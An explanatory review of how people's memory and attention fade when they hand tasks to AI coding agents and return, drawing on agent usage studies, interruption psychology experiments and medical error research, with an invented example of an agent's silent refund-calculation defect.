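# Human attention and error when people hand tasks to AI agents and take them back

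## What happens when a person delegates a task to an AI agent and returns to it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after producing an answer, an agent reads files or web pages, acts on what it finds, checks the result and continues, and the person who gave the instruction does not have to be present. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts the length of this independent work at "minutes or hours". Programmers adopted agents first, but Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates wider adoption to the beginning of 2026, when ordinary people began to let agents manage calendars, control browsers and read and write files on their computers.

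Once the agent is running, people often turn to something else. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. The developers treated monitoring an agent and waiting for it as separate activities. One spent the wait planning and instructing the next job, and another mentioned YouTube. Someone who has waited this way comes back to judge work they did not see happen. Automation researchers call this being out of the loop, meaning that the person has not followed an automated process and no longer knows its current state. It is still an open question how much this lowers their chance of noticing the agent's mistakes.

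### An example: refunds in a billing function

An invented example shows where mistakes can arise. A developer works for an online shop whose billing function charges customers and applies any discount code. She asks a coding agent to add refunds that support staff can issue, and tells it that all tests must pass. (Tests are small programs that run the code on sample inputs and compare the output with the expected answer.) Two minutes before a meeting, her calendar alerts her. Psychologists call the short time between such an alert and the interruption itself the interruption lag. She could use it to write down where the task stands, but she packs up her laptop instead.

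In the corridor, her phone shows a request from the agent for permission to run a command that adds a refund column to the test database. She allows it. When she returns to her desk forty-five minutes later, the agent has finished and left a short summary, a list of changed files and a report that every test passes.

The code is wrong, however. The agent calculated the refund from the list price, so a customer who used a discount code to buy a $100 item for $80 gets $100 back. The refund tests the agent wrote use only full-price orders. This is a silent defect, a mistake in an agent's work that no failed test or error message reveals. The conditions in the laboratory study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also distinguish between whether the agent's code is correct and whether its checks pass.

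### The four handoff points

A handoff point is a moment when work or a decision passes between person and agent. The four handoff points are the briefing at the start, a question or approval prompt during the run, an interruption by the person, and the return of finished work. An approval prompt is a request that the person allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. At every handoff point, the person needs to know the goal, what the agent has done, what it has assumed and what remains.

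| Handoff point | Goal | Done so far | Assumed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Customers get back what they paid | The shop can charge and discount, but not refund | Whatever the developer left out because it seemed obvious | The whole task |
| Approval prompt in the corridor | Same, if she still has it in mind | The agent has read the billing code and planned a database change | Possibly already the list price; the prompt shows only a command | The refund code and its tests |
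| Interruption (she could have stopped the run) | Same, or a changed one | Some files finished, others half edited | Visible only if she has been reading along | Depends on where she stops it |
| Return of finished work | Same, now 45 minutes old | Code, tests and a summary | Refund equals list price | Checking discounted orders, then release |

The assumptions are the hardest of these to recover. The developer can find the goal by rereading her request, and she can see what the agent did in the trace, the record the product shows her of the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots. But an assumption may appear only as a line of code that uses one price where it should use another, without being stated anywhere.

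Careful briefing helps, up to a point. One of the developers whom Park and colleagues observed usually writes down the situation, the success criteria and the cautions for the agent. Another explained that a plan never holds all of his or her intent, that the agent fills some of the gaps "by guessing", and that the guesses become visible only at review. Tang and colleagues analysed 11,579 sessions in code editors and found that developers rarely specify a task at the start and instead refine it as they go, according to the summary of their work in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). That is reasonable if the person stays, but if they leave after a rough first request, the agent has to work out the rest.

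Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how much people delegate in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent, and sometimes more than a hundred. The person would not always classify a decision as planning or execution in the same way. For example, whether to refund the list price or the price paid can look like a detail of execution, but the shop's owner would surely call it a decision about what to build.

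A person can also catch a wrong assumption while the agent is running, but only by checking its work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025, who rarely monitored agents live. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did tended to skim. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and agents then handled shorter tasks, so the finding may not describe everyone in late 2026. It suggests that people often don't use the third handoff point, which makes the last one more important for catching errors.

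The agent can also lose information between the time a person hands over a task and the time they return. Agents work from a context, the text of the session so far, and when it grows too long the software replaces it with a summary. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports such compaction in 7.8% of GitHub Copilot sessions, where it typically removed nearly three quarters of the text. Information can also be removed because a session sits idle. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a change, made in March 2026, that cleared Claude's older reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn, which made the agent "seem forgetful and repetitive". So a developer who returns from a long lunch and asks the agent why it chose the list price may be asking after its original reasoning has been removed.

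### How long agents run and why they stop

Anthropic timed individual turns in Claude Code for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic's guesses at the reason for the fall include a user base that doubled between January and mid-February and a return from hobby projects to narrower work tasks after the holidays.

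In later data, the median turn is still short, but the longest turns are mostly longer. Liu and colleagues measured GitHub Copilot turns in June 2026 and found a median of 63 seconds, a 90th percentile of 6.5 minutes and a mean of 6.6 minutes. On those numbers, the longest tenth of turns would account for at least two thirds of all running time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Their Claude Code turns had a median of 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, used a different set of Claude Code telemetry and found that the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than an hour. These studies cover different groups of users, so their numbers don't show a clean trend. The longest runs were in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), where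 five research agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft, without once asking for permission.

People can forget details of a task even when the agent's run is short, because they may not return as soon as it ends. If an agent finishes in six minutes while its user is in a meeting, the work waits until the meeting is over. Liu and colleagues report a median of 25 minutes of user idle time between turns, with a tail beyond a day from people who pick up an unattended session the next morning. Their measurements of idle machinery between turns give a median of only three to four minutes. The two sets of figures probably count different things, one by session and the other by gap, but the paper does not reconcile them. Idle time also includes time when the user is present, since someone who spends ten minutes reading the agent's code looks the same in the logs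 as someone who has left.

Some people also return to several tasks at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined use of OpenAI's agent Codex during one week of June 2026. It found that roughly two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at the same time. Inside the company, only about one worker in ten never did, and more than a quarter ran five or more at once at some point in the week.

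The reason for a stop determines what the returning person has to know. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions by cause, and these were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
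| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A person can supply a missing password with almost no context, but needs nearly all the context to choose between two approaches, the most common reason on the list. They have to recall the goal, understand what the agent has found out and see what each option would commit them to, which is hard to do on a phone in a corridor.

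Findings conflict on how often agents stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked clarifying questions in about 3% of turns, while people interrupted it in 4.5%. They note the discrepancy, which may be partly because the developers they studied were early adopters working in public repositories. If the lower rate of questions is closer to what most users experience, an agent will usually resolve an ambiguity without asking, and a person who is away will not learn that there was one.

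The pattern also changes with experience. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though Anthropic notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks and that the product's default setting starts everyone with manual approval. This interpretation also assumes that the person is present. Someone who has turned on automatic approval and gone to a meeting has no approval prompts to answer and cannot interrupt. If the agent also asks no questions, that person can influence the work only when briefing the agent and when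 returning to it.

### Slower work, new mistakes and missed mistakes

Suppose the developer returns from her meeting and needs five minutes to remember what she asked the agent to do. The only effect is that her work takes longer. Experiments on interruption often measure this delay as the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task.

Or suppose she makes a sequence error, in which a person resumes at the wrong step and so skips or repeats one. The live database needs the same new column as the test database, but she believes she has already added it. She releases the code without it, and refunds fail for every customer. She introduced this mistake herself, and it would have happened even if the agent's code had been perfect.

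The agent made the mistake that caused the overpaid refunds before she came back, and she failed to notice it. Missed agent errors are the least studied of the three outcomes, and they bear most directly on whether human review of agents works. They do not necessarily increase when the other two do. A developer who takes twenty minutes to rebuild her picture of the task may find the list price in the process, while one who resumes in seconds may have trusted the line about the tests. Evidence that breaks slow people down or make them lose their place is therefore only indirect evidence that they will miss an agent's errors. No published study seems to have both varied a person's absence and measured how many of the agent's errors they then caught.

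The catch rate is the share of an agent's errors that the person notices. Usage logs cannot supply it. Baumann and colleagues found that users push back, with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure, after about 46% of prompts. Some of this is surely vigilance, but the figure counts only the problems that people saw and objected to. When the developer releases the code with the list-price refund error, the log shows no pushback, just as it would if the code were right. To calculate a catch rate, someone has to know all the errors beforehand, usually by planting them. Even then, a study that counts only corrected errors will miss the ones that a person noticed and let pass.

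## How memory of a task fades while a person is away

The developer will notice that the agent's code refunds the list price only if she remembers, as she reads it, that customers should get back what they paid. She knew this rule when she wrote her request. Psychologists have a fairly exact theory of whether she will recall it after the meeting, but they have tested the theory almost entirely on absences of a minute or less.

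### The memory-for-goals model

In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) proposed an explanation of how people resume a task they have put aside. A goal, in their sense, is the mental representation of an intention, such as "next, try a refund on a discounted order". They treated goals as ordinary memories, which fade and interfere with each other. In older theories, goals were kept in something like a stack, so when a person finished the top one, the next was waiting, intact and in the right order. Altmann and Trafton built their model from parts of ACT-R, a computer simulation of human thinking that psychologists use to predict how long mental steps take and where they go wrong.

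Every memory in the model has a level of activation. When a person wonders what to do next, the most active goal comes to mind and directs what she does. A goal's activation depends on how often she has thought of it and how long ago she formed it:

m = ln(n/√T)

Here m is the activation, ln is the natural logarithm, n is the number of times she has called the goal to mind, and T is the goal's age in seconds. The model assumes that someone who concentrates on a goal can call it to mind about ten times a second, so one second of concentration gives an n of 10. If she then stops thinking about it, its activation falls:

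| Age of the goal | √T | 10/√T | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.24 | 4.47 | 1.5 |
| 65 seconds | 8.06 | 1.24 | 0.2 |
| 45 minutes | 51.96 | 0.19 | −1.6 |

A goal's strength falls by about 0.7 each time its age quadruples, so it fades quickly at first and slowly later. It loses as much between the 5th and the 20th second as between the 11th and the 45th minute. When its strength is below zero, a goal is too weak to come to mind without help. A goal with an n of 10 falls below zero after 100 seconds.

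The 45-minute figure lies far outside the range that anyone has tested. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) note in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* that the formula works reasonably well for "up to a few tens of seconds" and that the full ACT-R equation may do better over longer times. The full equation gives each retrieval its own age, while the short one assumes that retrievals are spread evenly over the goal's life. For someone who concentrates for a second and then walks away, the full equation gives almost the same values as the table, so it does not make the 45-minute figure any more reliable. Nobody knows n for a real developer in a meeting either, since she may think about refunds several times if the meeting is dull. So the −1.6 gives a direction and a rough size, but I would not trust it as a measurement of anyone's memory.

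An old goal fades, and to be recalled it must also be more active than newer goals. Altmann and Trafton call the activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. Suppose that, about a minute before she gets back to her desk, the developer spends a second deciding to send a colleague some sales figures. When that goal is 65 seconds old, its activation is 0.2, while that of the refund check is −1.6. The model adds random noise to every activation, which can change the outcome when two goals are close, but this gap is wide enough that she sits down and looks for the sales figures.

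She could concentrate harder on every goal, but in the model a very strong goal keeps intruding after she has finished with it. Altmann and Trafton calculated that one or two seconds of concentration per goal is the best compromise for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs and form a new goal roughly every seven seconds. In an existing dataset, people took about 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that needed planning, which is enough time for that much concentration and a little for working out the next step. Altmann and Trafton call this a "ballpark" prediction, which seems fair.

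When a goal has become less active in memory than competing goals, a person needs a cue to recall it. The cue can be anything in the surroundings or in her thoughts that is linked to the goal and makes it more active. The link forms only if she attends to the cue and the goal at about the same time before she leaves. She must then encounter the cue again when she returns, and it must be linked to few other goals. For example, a line of billing code would work as a cue if the developer was looking at it when she thought of discounted orders. The agent's chat window would be a weaker cue because it looks much the same for every task.

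### Longer and harder interruptions

If goals decay, people should take longer to resume after a longer interruption. For years, experimenters mostly failed to find this. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008), describe two well-known 1989 experiments in which Gillie and Broadbent interrupted a computer game for 30 seconds or 2.75 minutes and saw no harm from either. Monk and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the effect because they often timed whole tasks, which can hide a delay of a second or less at the moment of return, and because they used long interruptions, for which the model's curve is already nearly flat.

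Hodgetts and Jones (2006) avoided both problems by timing single moves in a puzzle. They found that people took longer to retrieve a goal after a longer interruption. The interruptions lasted 6 or 18 seconds, according to Monk and colleagues.

Monk and colleagues then tested more interruption lengths. Students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons for the start time, end time, day and channel. Every few seconds the screen switched to another task, where they followed an erratic aeroplane symbol with the mouse, and then switched back. In the first experiment, with 12 students, the resumption lag averaged 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds between clicks when nothing interrupted them. The lag grew as the interruption lengthened from 3 to 8 to 13 seconds.

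A second experiment, again with 12 students, tested absences of up to 58 seconds. The lag kept rising but ever more slowly, with most of the rise in the first 15 to 25 seconds. A logarithmic curve fitted the averages almost perfectly and gives a lag of about 1.2 seconds after 3 seconds away and 1.8 seconds after 58. The researchers decline to draw conclusions beyond one minute. Extending their curve to 45 minutes would give a lag of 2.5 seconds. But the experiment measured how long people took to find the next button on a video recorder, with the mouse pointer where they had left it and a card beside the screen listing the programme to record. The prediction therefore does not cover the time it takes to recall what a billing function is for.

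What people do during the break mattered too. In the third experiment, 36 students were split between a blank screen, the aeroplane, and a task in which they listened to letters and judged whether each came later in the alphabet than the one before. The lags averaged 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 seconds. With the letters, each extra second away added about 39 milliseconds to the lag, more than three times as much as with the blank screen. Monk and colleagues think that people with a blank screen keep calling the goal to mind, while the letters leave them no chance. Even the blank screen didn't stop the decline altogether. (The aeroplane gave a muddier result this time: the effect of duration, clear in the first two experiments, was no longer statistically reliable.)

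A meeting in which the developer has to speak is probably more like the letters than the blank screen. If so, she might forget less of her task during a quiet ten minutes in the kitchen than during a shorter but demanding phone call. The model suggests this, though it goes beyond anything the students did.

### Using the seconds before leaving

The interruption lag gives a person time to strengthen the goal and link it to a cue. Trafton and colleagues tested whether people use the time that way. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned attacks with imaginary tanks, deciding how much fuel and ammunition each tank should carry. The computer switched them to a radar task for about 30 seconds, ten times in each of three 20-minute sessions. Before each switch, eight of them saw a pair of eyes flash on the screen and then had eight seconds when they could look at the tank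 task but not touch it. The other nine had no warning. Everyone thought aloud throughout.

People who got a warning prepared without being told to, on average in 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for people who got no warning. Most of their remarks were about what to do next. One participant, for example, planned to adjust the munitions "when I come back". About four fifths of the remarks referred to something visible on the screen, as expected if people link their goals to cues around them.

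The warning saved about four seconds per return in the first session. By the second session, the difference between the groups was no longer reliable, because people without a warning had learned to resume faster. The researchers acknowledge that waiting eight seconds to save four is not worthwhile. Their model suggests that a warning of one or two seconds would have worked as well, but they did not test a shorter one.

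Pausing to prepare seems more worthwhile for someone leaving an agent to work, because the agent keeps running while she thinks and the pause need not delay the work. But the evidence that deliberate preparation helps is mixed. In a second 2006 study, described in the next part, Hodgetts and Jones mention experiments in which performance got worse when researchers encouraged people to rehearse or make notes during the lag. A note that the developer can read on her return differs from rehearsal because she doesn't have to remember what it says. These experiments provide little evidence about how good such a note has to be.

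### Coming back to a changed screen

According to the model, preparation helps only if the cue is still there after the interruption. Hodgetts and Jones tested this in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* with the Tower of London, a puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi in which people rearrange coloured discs to match a picture. Students at Cardiff University planned a six-move solution and began to carry it out. On some problems, a mood checklist that took about six seconds to fill in appeared after the third move. The researchers timed the fourth move.

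In one experiment with 24 students, that move took 3.5 seconds without an interruption and 6.65 seconds if the checklist had suddenly covered the whole screen. It took 4.81 seconds when the puzzle froze in view for two seconds before the checklist covered it, and almost the same time when a small checklist appeared in the corner with the puzzle visible behind it. The benefit seems to have come from a brief look at the puzzle before turning away, not from seeing it during the interruption.

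The researchers then swapped the colours of the discs during the break, both in the puzzle and in the picture to be matched, so that the same moves still solved it. The fourth move now took 5.69 seconds instead of 4.83. In a further experiment, changing the colour of the pegs, which has no bearing on the solution, made no difference, while new disc colours again slowed people by nearly a second. Finally, they combined a three-second pause with the colour change in a group of 40 students. The pause helped people return to the puzzle only when the discs had kept their colours.

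This fits the model's claim about cues well. It counts against a rival model by Anderson and Douglass, in which people don't prepare because they can usually reconstruct a forgotten goal from what they see. But Hodgetts and Jones point out that people may have been slower after a colour change because they stopped to check that their plan still applied. That kind of delay would be welcome when someone returns to an agent's work. People needed extra moves about as often with an interruption as without one, so any effect the break had on their memory slowed them down without making their solutions worse.

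### Memory for place and for half-finished thoughts

People may also remember where they were in a task without remembering what they were doing. In *Spatial memory guides task resumption*, Ratwani and Trafton (2008) had 13 students work down a column of 11 numbers and copy out the odd ones. They interrupted the students with 15 seconds of addition, then used an eye tracker to record where they looked when the column came back. More than half the time, the students' eyes landed within two numbers of where they had left off, usually a little above it.

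If people were using memory for location, an interruption that occupies the same kind of memory should disrupt them more. In a second experiment, half of 36 students did sums during the interruption, and the others judged whether pairs of rotated letters or digits matched or were mirror images. The sums were, if anything, harder, since students completed fewer of them with equal accuracy. Yet people resumed more slowly after the rotated figures (4.5 seconds versus 4.0) and missed their place by more (3.5 numbers versus 2.6). Ratwani and Trafton propose adding memory for place to the memory-for-goals model. In their view, people use memory for place to find the right cue, which then reminds them of the goal.

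It works because the column doesn't move. A developer may well remember that she was reading the code for discounts about halfway down a file, but if the agent has since inserted two hundred lines above it, she will look at the wrong code.

Borst, Taatgen and van Rijn, in *What Makes Interruptions Disruptive?* (2015), base their account on the problem state, the temporary information a person needs in the middle of a step, such as the digit to carry in a long addition. They argue that people can keep only one problem state immediately available, a limit known as the problem-state bottleneck. If the interrupting task also needs a problem state, the new one replaces the first, which the person then has to retrieve from memory. If either task doesn't need one, the interruption should do much less harm. They built this account into a computer model and found support for two of its predictions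 in new experiments.

The two accounts overlap a good deal. Both can explain why the letters in Monk and colleagues' experiment slowed people down so much, since the students could not rehearse the old goal and also had to hold the previous letter in mind. But the bottleneck account has more specific implications for when to leave. A developer who has just sent off a complete request has little half-finished thinking to lose. If she walks away while comparing two ways to round a refund, she loses the comparison, even if she remembers that the task is about refunds. Likewise, an approval prompt that arrives while she is explaining something in her meeting can make her forget what she was about to say.

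### When everything can be looked up

To some extent, people choose how much of a task to remember. Morgan, Patrick and colleagues, in *Improving memory after interruption* (2009), gave people a simple copying task and varied how hard it was to see the original. It was always visible, appeared when they moved the mouse to it, or appeared only after a further delay of a few seconds. The harder it was to look, the more people remembered. Those who had faced the delay also found it easier to resume after an interruption, but they worked more slowly overall.

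The usual explanation is that people settle on the mix of looking and remembering that takes the least effort. When looking again takes no effort, they have no reason to memorise.

A person who gives a task to a coding agent can later look up nearly everything about it, including her request, the agent's trace and the old version of every file, so she will probably memorize little of it before she leaves. This is sensible as long as she looks things up when she returns, but it fails if she believes she remembers the task well enough or doesn't know there is anything to look up. Rereading her own request takes seconds, but going through the trace of a forty-minute run may take more time than she is willing to give it. That may be why most of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues never opened the agent's reasoning on their own initiative.

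Agent products should put the few things a developer most needs, above all her original request, where she will see them without having to decide to look. Hiding information so that she memorises it would be a worse use of the finding. A delay before the request appears might strengthen her memory of it, but would also discourage her from checking whether that memory is right.

### Resuming a conversation with an AI agent

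Nearly all of this evidence is between one and two decades old and comes from puzzles and simulated equipment. *Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026) timed people as they resumed a conversation with an AI agent. Forty-eight people, recruited online, used their own phones to talk with a voice agent for several minutes. Some made plans, such as for a weekend away with three friends, and others talked about a difficult week. Two or three minutes into the conversation, a game of tic-tac-toe took over the screen without warning for 60 to 74 seconds, with the microphone muted and the agent paused.

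Half the participants saw an ordinary chat transcript. The others saw Souffleur, a display that reduces the conversation to a stack of short topic headings, each with a line for what has been decided. The researchers hoped the headings would act as cues to help people resume the conversation, but they found no reliable difference between the displays. Among the 39 people whose return could be timed, the median time from the end of the game to their first words was 2.9 seconds with the transcript and 3.3 seconds with the headings. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large effect, so it doesn't show that the two displays work equally well.

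Almost everyone went back to the topic they had left. The count was 33 of 39 by the stricter of two measures, in which a language model judged the transcripts. Wolter and colleagues think people forgot too little during a one-minute break in a short conversation for the display to help much, and that seems right. When they asked people how they had resumed the conversation, only eight of 46 mentioned the screen. Six of those eight had the transcript, and they had typically reread the last messages. The researchers conclude that a condensed display should show the latest exchange in full.

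Two details matter more for delegation than the lag does. First, when people summarized the conversation from memory afterward, they included only about a quarter of its key points. The summaries ran only 20 to 30 words or so, and nobody had a reason to make them thorough, so the figure surely understates what people knew. Still, someone can resume a conversation within three seconds, on the right topic, without being able to recount much of it. Second, seven people never resumed the conversation. They returned from the game, saw that they were allowed to end it, and did so. One explained that "I had the option available to finish the conversation, so I ended it". An agent's user who returns to a screen with an "accept" button can similarly finish the task without resuming it.

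### When the task moves on without the person

The task did not progress during the break in any of these experiments. The video recorder and the tanks stayed as participants had left them, and the voice agent was paused during the game. Hodgetts and Jones changed the look of their puzzle, but the planned moves still solved it. A participant who remembered where the task stood before the break therefore knew where it stood afterward. A developer with an equally good memory would be wrong about any files the agent had rewritten in the meantime.

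Her goal, including the refund rule, is still the same after the meeting, so the research on cues is of some use to her. If the model is right, the best reminder is something she was attending to when she thought of the rule, such as the wording of her own request or a customer's complaint. The agent's closing summary is new to her, so even a good one may do little to remind her what she meant unless it repeats words or examples she already connects with the task. Showing her original request beside the result should therefore help her memory more than showing the summary alone. This is an inference from puzzles with coloured discs, but it would be easy to test.

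Some of what the developer remembers when she returns will be out of date. Altmann and Trafton's simulation of a disc puzzle sometimes retrieved a goal to move a disc that was already in place, which they call a stale goal. Stale goals are easy to recognise in the puzzle because the disc's position is visible. But if the developer remembers that she still has to add a database column, she must find out whether the agent has added it, and to which database. If she guesses wrong, she makes a sequence error.

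No cue can remind her of the assumptions the agent made while she was away, such as its choice of the list price, because she never knew them. She has to discover them by reading or testing the code. She can only use what she remembers about the task to recognize when the code looks wrong.

For that, the standard has to come to mind at the right moment. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something when the occasion arises, such as checking discounted orders on reaching the refund code. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the memory for goals model to cover this kind of remembering and fits the result to data from a classic type of experiment. Of the theory's developments, this is the closest to the developer's problem, but participants in those experiments are told in advance what to watch for. The developer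 may never have intended to check discounted orders, because it had not occurred to her that the agent might use any price other than the one the customer paid.

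## What interruptions do to accuracy

In the experiments on fading goals, interruptions mainly made people slower. A delay of a second or two hardly matters to a developer returning from a forty-five-minute meeting. Resuming at the wrong step or approving a refund function that pays out too much matters much more. Researchers have good evidence that interruptions make people lose their place, but much less evidence on whether interruptions make people overlook someone else's mistake.

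### Losing one's place after a few seconds

People rarely slip up in routines they know well, which makes the slips hard to study. One earlier team had volunteers make 50 cups of coffee to collect enough slips. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) designed a task that produces errors faster. Each letter of UNRAVEL stands for a step. At every step the screen shows a letter and a digit, and the person makes one choice about them. They decide at U whether a character is underlined or italic, at N whether the letter is near the start of the alphabet or far from it, and at R whether a character is red or yellow. After L they start again at U.

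Any of the seven steps could be performed on any display, so the screen gave no clue about which step came next and people had to remember it. Each step had its own pair of keys, so the researchers could tell from a single key press which step the person thought they were on and whether they had made the right choice.

Three hundred students at Michigan State University did this for about half an hour each. Every six steps on average, a box replaced the display until they typed a few characters. Two hundred students typed four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, and the other hundred typed two, which took 2.8 seconds.

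When students returned from the longer interruption, they did the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. For the shorter interruption, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. Their first correct response was only slightly slower after the longer interruption (3.0 seconds instead of 2.7), and the shorter one caused no reliable delay, so a quick return was not evidence that a student had resumed at the right place.

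The error rate returned to normal from the second step onward, but Altmann and colleagues scored each step against the one before it. A student who skipped N and carried on correctly from R was therefore counted as making only one error, though in real work step N would still be undone.

Fading memory cannot be the whole explanation, since typing two letters took no longer than an ordinary step of the task. The researchers suggest that attending to one step makes the next one more active in memory. Typing the letters takes attention away from the current step, so the next one becomes less active just when the person needs it. The person may then do another step that is still active from recent use. After an interruption, students repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one, although in the group with the shorter interruption this difference could be due to chance.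 During uninterrupted work, skipping was more common than repeating.

Repeating a step is often harmless in software. If the developer tries to add the refund column twice, the database returns an error, but nothing warns her if she skips that step.

Students who were on the right step judged colours and letters as accurately just after an interruption as later on. Everything they needed for those judgements was on the screen or on a sheet of rules beside it. Altmann and colleagues conclude that interruptions harmed only the thinking that relied on something carried over from before the break.

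The setup probably encouraged errors, because the researchers asked anyone who scored above 90% to go faster. In most earlier studies, people resumed slowly after an interruption but made no more mistakes than usual. Altmann and colleagues think the fuller displays in those studies let people work out where they had left off. A developer's screen is full of similar cues, so she can probably also avoid a sequence error by taking more time.

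### Interrupted nurses and emergency physicians

On a hospital ward, repeating a step can mean giving a second dose. For *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), Westbrook, Woods and colleagues observed 98 nurses preparing and giving medicines on six wards of two teaching hospitals in Sydney. They observed 4,271 administrations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study shows clear link between interruptions, medication errors*. The researchers recorded interruptions and procedural failures as they happened, and found clinical errors by comparing their observations with the patients' medication charts.

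Interruptions occurred in 53.1% of administrations, according to Medical Xpress' *Interruptions associated with medication errors by nurses* (2010). Each one went with a 12.1% increase in procedural failures and a 12.7% increase in clinical errors:

| | No interruptions | Three interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural failure rate | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| Clinical error rate | 25.3% | 38.9% |

The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 7.4%). Westbrook and colleagues also found that experience did not protect nurses from clinical errors. Error rates were high even without interruptions, and in a summary of their work the researchers call interruptions "clearly only one contributor to errors".

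The researchers could not randomly assign nurses to be interrupted, so other factors may have caused both the interruptions and the errors. A complicated infusion takes longer to prepare than a tablet, which gives colleagues more time to interrupt and the nurse more chances to make a mistake. A chaotic afternoon can also increase both interruptions and errors. Statistical adjustment can remove the influence of such factors only if someone has measured them. Sometimes the error may come first, and a colleague interrupts because something looks wrong.

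In *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, 2018), observers shadowed 36 physicians in one Sydney emergency department for 120 hours. Twenty-eight of them wrote 239 medication orders while an observer was present. A pharmacist who did not know when the interruptions had occurred then checked the orders and found 208 errors. Most were minor errors in how the order was written, such as an unapproved abbreviation or a missing maximum dose. Only 27 were clinical errors, such as a wrong dose or a drug that was unsafe for that patient.

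Physicians faced 9.4 interruptions an hour while prescribing. Interrupted physicians made clinical errors at 2.82 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.23 to 6.49). Interruptions had no clear effect on errors of form, where the ratio was 1.08. The researchers explain that choosing the right drug takes more thought than writing an abbreviation.

The direction of the clinical result is believable, but its size is very uncertain. The statistical model estimated ten effects from those 27 errors, and some of the other estimates are implausibly large. It put the clinical error rate of the most junior doctors at 56 times that of consultants, with an interval from 4 to 761, and estimated that poor sleep multiplies the rate by 16. With so few errors, a handful of bad orders by one tired doctor could change all of these estimates.

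Other research on emergency departments does little to settle the matter. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a systematic review, links interruptions to heavier mental workload and delayed tasks across studies, but only one of the studies reported higher error rates. Simulations allow more control, and Westbrook and colleagues describe one in which every anaesthetist who responded to an interruption immediately then failed to check a blood product before transfusing it. The missed check resembles the developer's failure to try a discounted order. But the anaesthetists chose whether to respond immediately, so those who did may have been less careful in other ways too.

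### How programmers find their place again

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber (2009) analysed nearly 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. They counted a new session whenever a programmer returned after at least 15 minutes of inactivity, and measured the time until the programmer's first edit to the code.

In sessions that included editing, programmers made their first change within a minute only 10% of the time and took more than half an hour about 30% of the time. These delays are hundreds of times longer than the resumption lags in the laboratory, but the two measures are not comparable. The recordings don't show whether a programmer is trying to remember yesterday's task or thinking about a new one, so Parnin and Rugaber treat their figures as an upper bound on the time needed to resume.

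More detailed recordings from 12 programmers at one company show what they did in that time. They started editing without first looking at another part of the code in only 7.5% of sessions. They typically visited two to twelve places, with an average of seven. In 83% of sessions, they made their first change outside the block of code they had last edited. The researchers suggest that people like to stop at the end of a subtask, in which case the last edit does little to show what comes next.

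Some habits from that period are poorly suited to working with agents. In the larger group of 73 programmers, people looked at the history of changes to the code before their first edit in only 4% of sessions. Someone who made most of the recent changes herself may not need to check the history. But when an agent has worked on the code for forty-five minutes, the list of changes is the first thing to read, because a programmer who goes straight to the places she remembers may miss files the agent has changed.

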